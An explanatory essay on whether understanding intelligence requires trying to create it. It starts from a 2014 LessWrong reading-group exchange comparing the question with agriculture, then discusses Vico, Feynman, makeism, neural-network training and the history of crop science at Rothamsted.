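# Does understanding intelligence require trying to create it? The comparison with agriculture and its limits

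## The question and the exchange it comes from

The question of whether people can understand intelligence without trying to build it spans cognitive science (the study of how minds work), artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of science. Some hold that understanding will barely advance until people try to make something intelligent. Others reply that sciences often make progress on things nobody has made. One version of that reply is that people learned a great deal about growing crops long before anyone built an artificial cell that turns light into food.

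The dispute is older than today's AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a twentieth-century issue of the journal *Daedalus*, looked back on forty years of research. Its contributors disagreed about both the practical results and whether the work had added much to our understanding of the human mind.

### A thread from October 2014

The comparison with farming comes from an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ran the group on the forum LessWrong. The announcement, *superintelligence reading group*, lists twenty-nine weekly discussions, starting on 15 September 2014. The organiser was Katja Grace, a MIRI research assistant named in the Kurzweil Library's notice of the event, *Superintelligence reading group* (2014). The third week's thread, *Superintelligence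 Reading Group 3*, summarises Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence" as an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field of interest.

The fourth thread, *SRG 4*, went up in the second week of October. Its reading covered three ways to reach superintelligence other than programming a computer: improving human biology, connecting brains to machines, and organising people into better networks. Bostrom argues that because there are several paths, somebody will probably get there by one of them. In the comments, Grace asked what a reader has to assume about intelligence to accept Bostrom's arguments, since people disagree about what the word refers to. She asked, for instance, whether the claim about many paths requires intelligence to be a single thing.

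One participant answered that the only assumption needed was "that we will not significantly improve our understanding of what intelligence is" unless people try to create it, whether by reverse engineering, writing code or emulating brains. The participant argued that while intelligence is still poorly understood, the safe policy is to assume that it can bootstrap itself, meaning that an intelligent system could use its intelligence to become more intelligent. The participant put the number of lives at stake at 10⁵² and thought the policy right even for someone fairly confident that bootstrapping is impossible. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10⁵² lives is an expected loss of 10⁴⁶ lives.

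That reasoning holds only while the uncertainty lasts. If researchers could safely find out what intelligence is, they could settle whether it bootstraps before anyone took the risk. The assumption that they must try to build intelligence to understand it rules this out, because building it is dangerous.

A second participant disagreed, writing that understanding of agriculture had increased greatly without the creation of an artificial photosynthetic cell. The participant granted that photovoltaic panels exist but said they came much later. Someone then asked for the analogy to be spelled out, "including where it breaks". The first participant clarified the worry without returning to farming. They wrote that it applies in every world where learning more about intelligence also leads to more attempts to create it, whether because creation has become feasible or out of curiosity or an urge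 for power. In those worlds, the risk rises before the facts come in, and then it either plummets or shoots up. If it plummets, the extra knowledge looks splendid in hindsight, but if it shoots up, "we are likely dead".

The original remark was that understanding intelligence depends on trying to create it, while the clarification was that attempts to create it follow from understanding. A person could accept either claim without the other, and the farming example bears only on the first. Whether knowledge of a thing tends to lead people to build it is a separate historical question.

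The farming reply also doesn't quite address the first participant's assumption, which was about *attempting* to create intelligence, even if the attempt fails. The second participant spoke instead of successfully creating a photosynthetic cell. To answer the assumption directly, the second participant would have to show from the history of plant science that understanding grew while nobody was trying to build such a cell.

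### Three claims that people run together

Baking bread can illustrate three different claims about how making something relates to understanding it. "You will never really understand bread until you have tried to bake it" is a necessity claim. For intelligence, this is the claim that understanding will not improve much unless people try to create it. "She bakes a perfect loaf, so she must know how bread works" is a sufficiency claim, like the claim that anyone who succeeds in creating intelligence must understand it. "Bake six loaves with different amounts of yeast and you will learn something" is only a usefulness claim, like the claim that trying to create intelligence is one good way among others to learn about it.

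A food chemist who has never touched dough is a problem for the necessity claim, and a baker who follows a family recipe without having heard of carbon dioxide is a problem for the sufficiency claim. Neither example counts against the usefulness claim, which makes it an easy position to fall back on.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) coined the word "makeism" for the view that people can build cognition and that building it is sufficient for explaining it. Some makeists add that building it is also necessary. Van Rooij and colleagues reject all of these claims, and one of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell which claim a writer is making. In the late 1970s the AI researcher Wendy Lehnert pointed out that psychologists would struggle to design an experiment showing how people answer a question as simple as "What's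 your name?", but that a programmer can write a model of the process, run it and see where it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues think the passage expresses, or at least encourages, the sufficiency claim, but they cannot tell whether Lehnert also believed the necessity claim. The words they quote seem to commit her to little more than the claim that building models is useful. They do want to keep her point that a model's failures are informative.

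*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) offers a more recent and more careful version of this idea. It proposes that cognitive scientists can now build models that solve the real problems natural minds solve, and then work out how those solutions work. The second step is necessary because a working model is not in itself an explanation.

### What counts as understanding, and what counts as creating

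A baker who knows that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen has practical knowledge, which means she knows what to do to get a result. Explanatory understanding means knowing how something works well enough to say what would change if its parts or conditions were different. A baker with this understanding knows that yeast feeds on sugars and gives off gas, and that a stretchy protein network in the dough traps the gas, so she can predict how dead yeast or gluten-free flour will affect the loaf without trying either.

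Engineers often build things they don't fully understand. Even *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, which mainly argues that computation can never produce understanding, grants that people do not always need deep understanding to engineer a device for a given job. *Making sense of transformer success* starts from such a case. It treats the success of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, as a fact that still needs a mechanism to explain it. The paper makes a comparison with powered flight. A good account of how flight is possible covers birds, bats, jets and hang gliders, since all of them obey the same laws. An explanation of intelligence that was equally general would tell people much more than how to build another intelligent system.

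"Creating" can also range from full creation, which means making a working instance of the thing, to partial rebuilding, which means putting together some components of a natural system outside it to test how they work. The Max Planck Society's *Photosynthesis in a droplet* describes how a team in Marburg led by Tobias Erb built a platform that automatically produces cell-sized compartments able to carry out photosynthesis. The team calls them artificial chloroplasts, after the parts of a plant cell where photosynthesis happens. These droplets are a partial rebuilding, well short of full creation, which would mean making a living photosynthetic cell from scratch.

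Simulation is different again, since a model of a thing need not be an example of it. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) makes the related point that a hurricane is not shown to be a computing system just because a computer can model it. A simulated hurricane is clearly not a hurricane, because it does no physical damage, but whether a simulated mind is a mind is open to dispute. A program that simulates a person adding two numbers really does add them. Anyone who believes that thinking is a form of computation will likewise say that a good enough simulation of thinking really thinks, so that simulating intelligence well enough would mean creating it.

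How much a model can teach about its original also depends on what the two have in common. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) separates functional models, which match only the inputs and outputs of a natural system, from structural models, whose inner workings are constrained to resemble the system's. On this account, only structural models can serve as "computational experiments" that lead researchers to revise a theory of the original. The solar panel in the 2014 thread is at best a functional model of a leaf. Both capture energy from light, but by quite different means, so building a solar panel teaches little about leaves.

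The first participant's list of attempts to create intelligence included reverse engineering, which could make the necessity claim trivial. Much of brain science consists of working out how an existing system does what it does. If all of that work counts as trying to create intelligence, the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute and has little content. It is informative only if trying to create intelligence means trying to make a system that works.

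### What intelligence means, and how people now make AI systems

A workable definition of intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this breadth with a chess player who can also reason about why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later draw on the episode when writing a novel. Intelligence in this sense is not the same as what an IQ score measures. In comments that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ scores as a measure of differences among people but considers them irrelevant to AI because they are only weakly connected to any mechanism.

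Intelligence may not have a single underlying mechanism. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2023) warn that the everyday notion of intelligence may not refer to one well-defined capacity. If they are right, trying to create intelligence could be necessary for understanding some capacities but not others.

People in MIRI's circle had taken up a version of this problem before the reading group met. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) contrasted two pictures. In one, efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as much of physics does. The AI pioneer John McCarthy took a similar view when he guessed that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the ideas. In the other picture, human intelligence is a collection of special tricks. Salamon and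 colleagues leaned modestly towards simple principles, noting that brain size correlates with intelligence across species and that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates.

They called this evidence extremely preliminary, but most of it came from animals and human culture, with the record of AI research as only one source among several. Animals and people are examples of intelligence that nobody had to build. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, whose earlier work Salamon and colleagues cite for the Swiss army knife metaphor, argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023) that researchers should begin by studying humans. He writes that thinking machines already exist, since he is one, and that understanding them would be extraordinarily useful to anyone who wants to make more.

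In 2014 the reading group described the AI route to superintelligence as developing intelligent algorithms "by hand", which would require builders to understand at least the parts they wrote. AI developers have since taken a different approach. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes recent progress to finding ways to "grow" AI systems rather than to any deeper understanding of intelligence.

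They grow a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The output goes to units in the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights or more, which start as random values.

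In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every word or fragment of a word). The training program compares this with the word that actually came next and computes an error, the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and finds, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Each weight *w* takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

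*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is its slope with respect to the weight, and η is a small step size that the engineers choose. Computers repeat the cycle over trillions of words. Later stages adjust the same weights again, for example by rewarding good answers or completed tasks. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* had already pointed out that backpropagation can be faster than an evolutionary search by a factor as large as the number of weights, because it computes the slope for every weight at once, while evolution has to try out variants.

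Engineers write the training program, design the network and choose the data, but they do not write the weights, and nobody can tell what a network has learned just by reading its billions of weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations happen inside. People can now make a capable system without being able to explain it, which counts against the claim that creating intelligence is sufficient for understanding it. It does not affect the claim that trying to create intelligence is necessary for understanding it.

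Whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain in great detail and run a computer model of it, would let people create intelligence with even less understanding of how it works. Another commenter in the same thread likened it to stealing a technology rather than designing one.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Someone who holds that understanding intelligence requires trying to create it may appeal to a general principle, that nobody gets far in understanding a thing without trying to make it. One counterexample would refute that principle, but it has to meet two conditions. The understanding must be explanatory, since better harvests alone would show only practical knowledge, and it must have developed without attempts to build the thing. Farming and photosynthesis may provide such a case, and so may other sciences.

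The 2014 assumption, however, was only about intelligence. Refuting the general principle removes one reason to believe the assumption but does not show that it is false. Intelligence could be an exception, perhaps because a living human brain is so much harder to take apart than a leaf. Direct evidence has to come from mathematics, or from studies of brains and behaviour, that greatly improved our understanding of intelligence without any attempt to build it. Even given a clear case, a defender could argue that the gain was too small, since "significantly" sets no threshold. The assumption was also a forecast, so a defender could accept every past gain and reply that researchers have already made most of the discoveries those methods allow.

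Experiments on AI systems can show that building them taught researchers something, which supports the claim that building is useful for understanding intelligence. They are poor evidence that building is necessary, because nobody can compare our history with one in which people studied intelligence just as hard and built nothing. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that building is sufficient, because a single working system whose makers cannot explain how it works is enough to refute it.

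A philosophical argument could in principle establish, without historical evidence, that understanding intelligence requires trying to create it. This would follow if the argument showed that knowing a thing consists at least partly in being able to make it. But the same argument would apply to leaves as much as to minds, so a single clear case of plant scientists understanding something they could not make would count against it.

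## Philosophical arguments that knowing requires making

### Vico: the true and the made

Giambattista Vico, who taught rhetoric in Naples, made the best-known attempt to show that knowledge consists in making. In *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710), he held that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are the same. He argued that God knows nature completely because God made it. People know geometry because they make it out of definitions and postulates, but they cannot know nature in the same way because they did not make it.

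Vico applied the principle to minds too. Descartes had built his philosophy on the certainty that he was thinking. Vico replied that even a sceptic is certain of that, and that being sure one thinks is different from knowing how thinking comes about. Turned into an argument about intelligence, the principle has three premises:

1. To know a thing is to know the causes that produce it.
2. Only the maker of a thing knows those causes.
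3. People did not make the human mind.

It follows that people do not know the human mind, and that they would have to make one to know it. The first premise is reasonable, since explanatory understanding also involves causes. The problem is the claim that only makers know causes. In 1628 the physician William Harvey argued that blood circulates, partly from experiments in which he tied bands around people's arms. A very tight band stopped blood from reaching the hand, while a looser one let it in but kept it from returning, so the veins swelled. Harvey could say what would change under different conditions, though he had never made a heart. Making something is also not enough for understanding it, since parents make new minds without knowing how brains work.

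Vico could reply that Harvey lacked knowledge in the strict sense, the kind that God has of nature. But the necessity claim is about whether understanding will improve much, and Harvey's plainly did. Also, by Vico's principle, someone who tries to build a mind and fails knows minds no better than before, because they haven't made one, whereas the participant in the 2014 thread was counting on attempts to be informative.

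Vico's favourite example, geometry, weakens the argument further. Geometers make triangles by defining them. If that counts as making, then a theorist who defines an idealised reasoner and proves things about it has also made what they know, without building a machine. In the later *New Science*, Vico argued that people can know history because people made it. But a historian of Rome did not make Rome, and only has a human mind in common with the Romans who did. By that reasoning, people already have some inside knowledge of intelligence.

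### Feynman's blackboard

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was still on his blackboard at Caltech. The biologist Christina Agapakis, in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, writes that synthetic biologists quote it more than any of his other lines. She adds that Feynman was a theorist, not an engineer, in a field better known for creating equations than objects.

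Another line on the board, "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved", which is also the title of a McGill Library source, suggests that by "create" Feynman meant working out a result for himself. *Feynman*, a set of online notes, interprets him as meaning that he could rederive a theoretical result from a blank sheet of paper, not that he had to build a particle accelerator. Advice on studying often interprets "create" the same way. *Create to Understand* (2025), a blog post, contrasts creation with memorising and lists the ability to reconstruct an idea from first principles as one of the benefits of creation.

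Feynman's working habits fit this reading, though two lines on a blackboard are too little to establish what he meant. Tony Hey, in *Memories of Richard Feynman*, recalls bringing new results to Feynman's office in the early 1970s. Feynman would listen, correct them and then derive them again in several ways, explaining that he trusted a result more once he could reach it by different routes. Similarly, when he studied a Mayan manuscript, he ignored the existing translation, pretended to be the first person to find it, and worked out from its bars and dots that it predicted eclipses and the phases of Venus.

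Feynman also once apologised to his students for having no elementary explanation of a rule about the spin of particles, and said this probably meant that physicists did not completely understand the principle behind it. He lacked a derivation, and about twenty years later he used his belt to show Hey a new way of seeing the rule. He studied protons without building any. He compared colliding two protons to smashing two watches together and examining the gears that came out, and said that firing an electron at a proton was simpler because there was only one watch to look at.

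AI and brain researchers tend to take the line more literally. DiCarlo (2022), in *What would it mean to understand intelligence?*, quotes it and concludes that if people can't yet build intelligent technologies, they must be missing some understanding. This assumes that anyone who understood intelligence could build it, which is doubtful because building also takes materials, tools and money. Even if the assumption is true, it makes building a test of understanding. A pupil who fails an exam may not have understood the lessons, but it doesn't follow that pupils can learn only by sitting exams.

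The test has also become less informative. DiCarlo's evidence in 2022 included frustrating conversations with Siri and Alexa. AI assistants have since improved enormously, largely because developers trained networks that nobody fully understands, so the improvement doesn't show that understanding has advanced as much. DiCarlo's other test remains more informative. He argued that researchers who understood human intelligence would be able to do much more about brain disorders and learning disabilities. Treating these conditions may therefore demonstrate understanding as much as building a mind would.

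Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) opens with the same quotation but treats understanding minds and recreating them as separate goals that support each other. One of its examples is temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Experiments on animals inspired the method, and work on artificial learners then changed how neuroscientists interpret dopamine signals. This is good evidence that trying to create intelligence helps people understand it, but not that neuroscientists could have reached their new interpretation only that way.

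### Understanding by building

Some roboticists have turned the idea into a research method. In *Learning Body Models*, Hoffmann (2021) describes the "synthetic methodology", or "understanding by building", which he takes from the AI researchers Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier. Its goals are to understand natural intelligence, find general principles of intelligent behaviour and build useful machines. Grey Walter pioneered the method, building electronic machines that responded to light at a time when most researchers had no access to a computer. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg later took it up in *Vehicles*, a book about simple carts whose behaviour looks purposeful.

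One of Braitenberg's carts has a wheel on each side, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light it receives, the faster that motor turns. The cart has no memory, map or program.

Suppose there is a lamp ahead and to the left. The left sensor might read 6 units of light and the right sensor 4. If each unit adds one centimetre per second to the speed of the wheel, the right wheel moves at 6 centimetres per second and the left wheel at 4. The cart as a whole moves forward at 5 centimetres per second, and because its right side is moving faster, it swings left, towards the lamp. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the rate of turning is the difference in speeds divided by that distance:

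(6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second

As the cart turns to face the lamp, the two readings become equal and the cart straightens out. If it turns too far, the right sensor gets more light and brings it back. Both sensors get more light as the cart approaches, so both wheels speed up until it hits the lamp. If someone uncrosses the wires, more light on the left sensor makes the left wheel faster. The cart then swings away from the lamp and slows down as the light fades.

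Braitenberg described the first cart as aggressive and the second as a coward. An observer who didn't know about the wires might suppose that the first cart recognises lamps, dislikes them and plans its attack, but the builder knows that two wires are enough to produce this behaviour. Braitenberg thought that it is generally easier to invent a mechanism and find out what it does than to watch behaviour and guess the mechanism, and that people who guess tend to imagine something too complicated.

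This is a real advantage, but it doesn't make building necessary. Hoffmann writes that Braitenberg built the vehicles, yet the book presents them as thought experiments, and a reader can learn the lesson by following the wires on paper. An outsider can also tell the two carts apart with a simple experiment. When the left sensor is covered, the cart with crossed wires turns right, because only its left wheel is running, while the cart with uncrossed wires turns left. The cart proves that two wires could produce behaviour like a moth's approach to a lamp, but only a study of moths could establish whether anything similar happens inside them.

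Hoffmann lists several benefits of putting a theory into a robot. The theory has to be explicit and complete to be tested this way. Researchers can check whether a machine built on a theory of walking walks, and if it does something unexpected, they can look for the same behaviour in animals. They can also do experiments that would be impossible or unethical on people. For example, Yasuo Kuniyoshi's laboratory in Tokyo modelled a developing foetus to compare the effects of spreading touch sensors evenly and unevenly over the body.

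Building has sometimes changed a researcher's mind about intelligence. Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots and concluded that at very simple levels of intelligence, internal models of the world get in the way, and that it is better "to use the world as its own model". These are all good reasons to build, but none of them rules out learning from natural specimens. Hoffmann's own research uses experiments with infants exploring their bodies to inform models on humanoid robots.

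Weinbaum and Veitas go further in *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), published two months after the LessWrong exchange. They state that building a model of cognitive development is "the only effective way" to understand general intelligence. They reason that a model of one skill captures how an agent handles a familiar type of problem, whereas an agent shows general intelligence when it meets a problem it has no idea how to solve. Skills for new problems come from development, so researchers need to understand development.

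That is a good argument for studying development, but it doesn't show that anyone has to build a developing system. The paper draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, which he developed by observing and questioning children. Its model is a description that Weinbaum and Veitas hoped to turn into a working system later. If the description improves anyone's understanding, it does so before the system exists.

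### The gaps in verbal theories

The best argument for the necessity claim starts from a weakness in theories that people state only in words. Take the theory that people solve problems by recalling relevant information and ignoring the rest. It sounds sensible until someone tries to program it. The program needs a way to decide what is irrelevant, and the obvious way is to examine every piece of information, which is exactly the work that ignoring things was meant to avoid. Readers miss the problem because their own minds pick out what is relevant so easily. The argument runs:

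1. Verbal theories of the mind leave out important steps, and readers fill them in without noticing.
2. Understanding will not improve much while those gaps stay hidden.
3. Only a running program exposes them, because a computer carries out only the steps it has been given.

So understanding of the mind will not improve much unless people write and run programs.

The first premise is hard to deny. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* lists removing ambiguities among the reasons cognitive scientists build models. The AI researcher Wendy Lehnert thought that a program's interesting failures were those in which the underlying theory had missed a critical problem or handled one badly. A psychologist can miss such a problem for years if no experiment raises it.

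The claim that only a running program can expose gaps in a theory is too strong. A careful theorist can find the difficulty about relevance by trying to write down the steps without a computer, and a mathematical proof can expose a missing assumption just as well. Running a program is still valuable when a theory has many interacting parts, because people are bad at working out in their heads what the parts will do together. Programs can also hide gaps, because programmers often add an arbitrary rule to get the program working, and it may then be unclear whether the theory or the rule produced the result.

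Even if the argument works as it stands, its conclusion is about writing and running models, and most models are not attempts to create intelligence, just as a model of a cold front is not an attempt to make weather. A program that tests a theory of how people answer one kind of question is a partial model, and its failure can be informative even if the program is not close to intelligent.

The argument also fits current AI badly, because it depends on a programmer having to spell out each step of a theory, and developers who train a neural network don't do that. If their ideas about relevance have a gap, the network may learn to pick out relevant information anyway, and the developers may never find out what they had missed. So the best reason to think that building is necessary applies mainly to hand-written programs, and much less to the method that has produced the most capable systems.

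A defender could say that partial models miss the most important gaps in our understanding, which concern how the parts work together. Theories of memory, language and planning might each work alone but fail when combined. DiCarlo makes a similar point in urging researchers to build and test integrated models rather than wait for knowledge of the components to come together on its own. This gives some support to more ambitious building. But researchers can combine two or three capacities without attempting a whole mind, and they can study how the parts work together in people. To establish the necessity claim, a defender would have to show that some important gap appears only in an attempt at a complete intelligence, and that no study of a living brain would reveal it. That could be true, but the argument gives no reason to expect it.

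### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues bring these ideas together under the name makeism. It starts from computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation or that people can explain it as one. Makeists draw up to three further conclusions:

- (a) People can build cognition in computers.
- (b) Building cognition is sufficient for explaining it.
- (c) Building cognition is necessary for explaining it.

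Anyone who hopes to explain cognition and thinks that explaining it requires building it must also believe that people can build it, though this belief is often unstated.

*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, collects examples of such arguments. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described reverse engineering the mind as a way to "prove, through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works". Another philosopher, Marcin Miłkowski, wrote that replicating a mechanism in a different medium is the only way to make sure we understand it. Both claims are about confirming an explanation. Someone could have a correct explanation of a mechanism, and good evidence for it, before anyone carried out the final check that Miłkowski wants.

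Van Rooij and colleagues reject makeism mainly because they deny that people can build cognition, citing a theorem that learning human-like behaviour from examples is computationally intractable. This objection is compatible with the claim that building cognition is necessary for explaining it. If both are right, nobody will ever explain cognition. The objection threatens the 2014 assumption even less, because that assumption requires only that people try, and people can learn from trying to do the impossible. Johann Böttger, for example, was an alchemist who had been trying to make gold before he produced the first true European porcelain in 1708.

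Their other main objection, which does not depend on the theorem, is that many different mechanisms can do the same job. One program might sort a list of numbers by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and another by taking each number in turn and inserting it where it belongs. Either method could be carried out by a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people passing cards around. So a machine that matches human behaviour might work completely differently from a human. Timing and errors can rule out some mechanisms, but a match in behaviour alone can't identify the right one.

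Guest and colleagues illustrate this with computers that the Soviet Union and its allies built to run software written for IBM's System 360. IBM's machines reached the market in 1965, and the first copies appeared by 1971. The copies could run IBM's programs, but their parts and designs often differed, and one model combined features that no single IBM machine had. Someone who studied only that model would have learned one way to run IBM's software but drawn some false conclusions about IBM's hardware. An AI system that talks like a person could mislead psychologists in the same way, which is why Van Rooij and colleagues call such systems "decoys".

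This is a strong objection to the sufficiency claim but not to the necessity claim, since something can be required without being sufficient. Van Rooij and colleagues also blame makeism for AI and psychology drifting apart after a close early partnership. They quote Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that machines would be able to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". Disappointed hopes may well have contributed to the split, but the quotations are better evidence that some researchers held makeist views than that those views caused the split.

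Their alternative, using computation as a tool for building theories, bears most directly on the necessity claim. A researcher first describes a mental capacity as a problem, specifying what information goes in and what should come out. The researcher then asks whether any procedure could solve the problem, and whether it could do so in a realistic time. If not, the theory needs revising. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, argue that this kind of analysis can make a theory minimally plausible before anyone collects data.

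Suppose a psychologist proposes that people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent combination of the beliefs open to them. If a person can accept or reject each of 50 beliefs, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Checking a million every second would take about 36 years, and adding ten more beliefs would make it take 1,024 times as long. There might be a faster method, so the psychologist would try to prove whether one exists. If there is none, people can't be doing what the theory describes, and the psychologist might propose instead that they settle for a combination that is coherent enough in some specified way. That would improve the theory without anyone trying to build a system that forms beliefs.

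Van Rooij and colleagues still use simulations as computerised thought experiments, to find out what a proposed mechanism could or could not do. They object only when researchers mistake the model for the mind. In practice, this is close to the use of simulations that the argument about gaps supports, and Lehnert could have accepted most of it.

### Would a complete theory be a program?

One more argument connects understanding with creation, and its conclusion is easy to misread:

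1. Intelligence is a form of computation.
2. A complete theory of a computation specifies every step.
3. Anyone who can specify every step can write a program that carries them out.
4. Running that program on a suitable computer would produce intelligence.

So anyone who had a complete theory of intelligence would be able to create it.

Several of the premises are open to dispute. Some philosophers deny that intelligence is computation. Others would say that simulating a reasoner doesn't produce reasoning, just as simulating a leaf doesn't produce sugar. A good explanation may also leave out many steps, as an explanation of why bread rises leaves out the path of each gas bubble. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that complete understanding would bring the ability to create intelligence, not that reaching it requires trying to create intelligence. Someone who knows every street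 in a town could draw a map of it, but may have learned the streets by walking around without ever trying to draw one.

In a 1963 passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote, the early AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman expected researchers to explain human thinking through observation, experiment, analysis and modelling. They said that computers could then be programmed to carry out the processes "thus explicated". In their account, modelling helps researchers reach the explanation, but a machine that can do everything a mind does comes afterwards.

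A defender of the necessity claim might answer that completing the theory would also complete the program, so nobody could finish understanding intelligence without creating it. But writing a program is different from running it. More importantly, the answer applies only to a complete theory. The necessity claim is that understanding will not improve *much* without attempts at creation, and a theory can improve a great deal while it is still far too incomplete to run. If every partial theory counts as an attempt to create intelligence because somebody might one day finish it, the claim becomes trivial.

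Making something does not guarantee understanding it either. The weights and code of a trained network specify every step of its computation exactly, but someone can have a copy of both without understanding what they do.

If the premises are true, they matter most for the worry that the first participant in the 2014 thread went on to describe, about worlds where learning more about intelligence leads to more attempts to create it. A nearly complete theory would be nearly a set of instructions for creating intelligence, and its discoverers could not count on everyone else not to follow them. That would be a reason for caution about the last stages of understanding intelligence, even if people could reach them without building anything.

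## What agriculture and photosynthesis research learned without building a plant

People have grown wheat for about ten thousand years without making a wheat plant from its chemical parts. In that time they learned how to get bigger harvests and, much later, how a leaf turns light, water and air into sugar. Attempts to build parts of a plant helped somewhat in explaining how leaves make sugar, but contributed nothing to the bigger harvests.

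### From lupins to field trials

For most of its history, farming relied on practical knowledge. In the first century AD the Roman writer Columella advised farmers to sow lupins on poor land and plough them in. The advice was good, but nobody could explain it until the 1880s, when Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed that bacteria in swellings on the roots of plants like lupins take nitrogen from the air. So the 2014 reply has to depend on what people learned once they began to ask why such methods work, rather than on better harvests.

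The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and gave it only water for five years. According to his account, published in 1648, the tree then weighed about 169 pounds, while the soil had lost a couple of ounces. Van Helmont concluded that the tree had made its wood from water. He had overlooked the air, but his measurements were evidence that very little of the 164 pounds the tree gained had come from the soil.

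By the early nineteenth century many writers believed that plants live on humus, the dark remains of dead plants in soil. The German chemist Justus von Liebig attacked this view in 1840. He pointed out that forests and meadows produce a great deal of carbon every year although nobody manures them, and that their soil doesn't run out of humus. He argued that the carbon comes from carbon dioxide in the air and that the soil supplies minerals such as potassium and phosphorus. Liebig also popularised a rule from another chemist, Carl Sprengel, that the scarcest nutrient limits growth:

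yield = the smallest of the yields that the supply of each nutrient would allow

According to the law of the minimum, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a crop's needs limits its yield. If a field has enough phosphorus for 3 tonnes of wheat, enough potassium for 4 tonnes and enough nitrogen for 1 tonne, it will yield 1 tonne, and doubling the phosphorus will change nothing. Adding plenty of nitrogen will raise the yield to 3 tonnes, where phosphorus becomes the limit. The rule is too simple, but anyone who knows it can predict yields under conditions they have never tried, which explanatory understanding requires.

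Liebig applied the rule badly. He believed that rain and air gave crops enough nitrogen, and the fertiliser he began selling in 1845 failed, partly because it supplied so little nitrogen. By then the landowner John Bennet Lawes and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert were running a better test at Rothamsted, north of London. Chemists already knew that crops and farmyard manure contain nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium, sodium and magnesium, but as Rothamsted Research (1991) explains, nobody had systematically studied the effect of each one alone.

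Lawes and Gilbert sowed wheat on a field named Broadbalk in autumn 1843. They divided it into long strips and put farmyard manure on one, nothing on another and different combinations of the five elements on others. They varied the treatments a little in the first few seasons, according to Rothamsted Research's *Broadbalk Winter Wheat* (2006), and had settled most of them by 1852. After that, each strip got much the same treatment every year.

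Over the rest of the century, the unfertilised strip averaged a little under 1 tonne of grain per hectare. Minerals without nitrogen added only about a tenth of a tonne. Minerals plus 96 kilograms of nitrogen gave a little over 2 tonnes, close to the yield from farmyard manure. The same amount of nitrogen without minerals gave roughly 1.4 tonnes. So nitrogen was the main limit on this field, contrary to Liebig's expectation, but wheat needed the minerals too. A farmer could also replace manure with a few chemicals.

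The experiment is still running. The unfertilised strip yields about as much as it did in Victorian times, while the best strips, with modern varieties and crop rotation, often yield more than 8 tonnes. A recent review, described in Seed Today's *Review of world's longest running field experiment underscores its continuing value*, concluded that even modest amounts of fertiliser and agrochemicals can maintain yields, although the managers had to change parts of the experiment to control acidity, weeds and disease.

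A weakness of Broadbalk is that most treatments have only one strip. If the strip with the most nitrogen also has the best soil, an observer may attribute the soil's effect on yield to the fertiliser. Rothamsted hired the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1919 to analyse its records. To address this problem, he proposed in the mid-1920s splitting a field into many small plots and assigning treatments to them at random.

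Suppose there are eight plots and four of them get fertiliser. The number of ways to choose the four is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

If the fertiliser does nothing, each plot will yield the same with or without it, and the chance of drawing the four best of the eight plots by lot is 1 in 70. So if the four fertilised plots yield the most, the farmer has good reason to think the fertiliser worked. Nobody needs a theory of how fertiliser acts to run such a trial, and medical researchers later adopted the method to test drugs.

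Meanwhile, breeders were learning how plants inherit traits. In 1866 Gregor Mendel reported that a trait in peas could disappear in one generation and return in about a quarter of the next. Other botanists rediscovered his results in 1900, and in 1905 Rowland Biffen at Cambridge reported the same pattern for wheat's resistance to yellow rust, a fungal disease. A breeder who crossed a resistant wheat with a high-yielding one and saw no resistant plants in the first generation would once have given up. After Biffen's work, the breeder could expect about a quarter of the next generation to be resistant.

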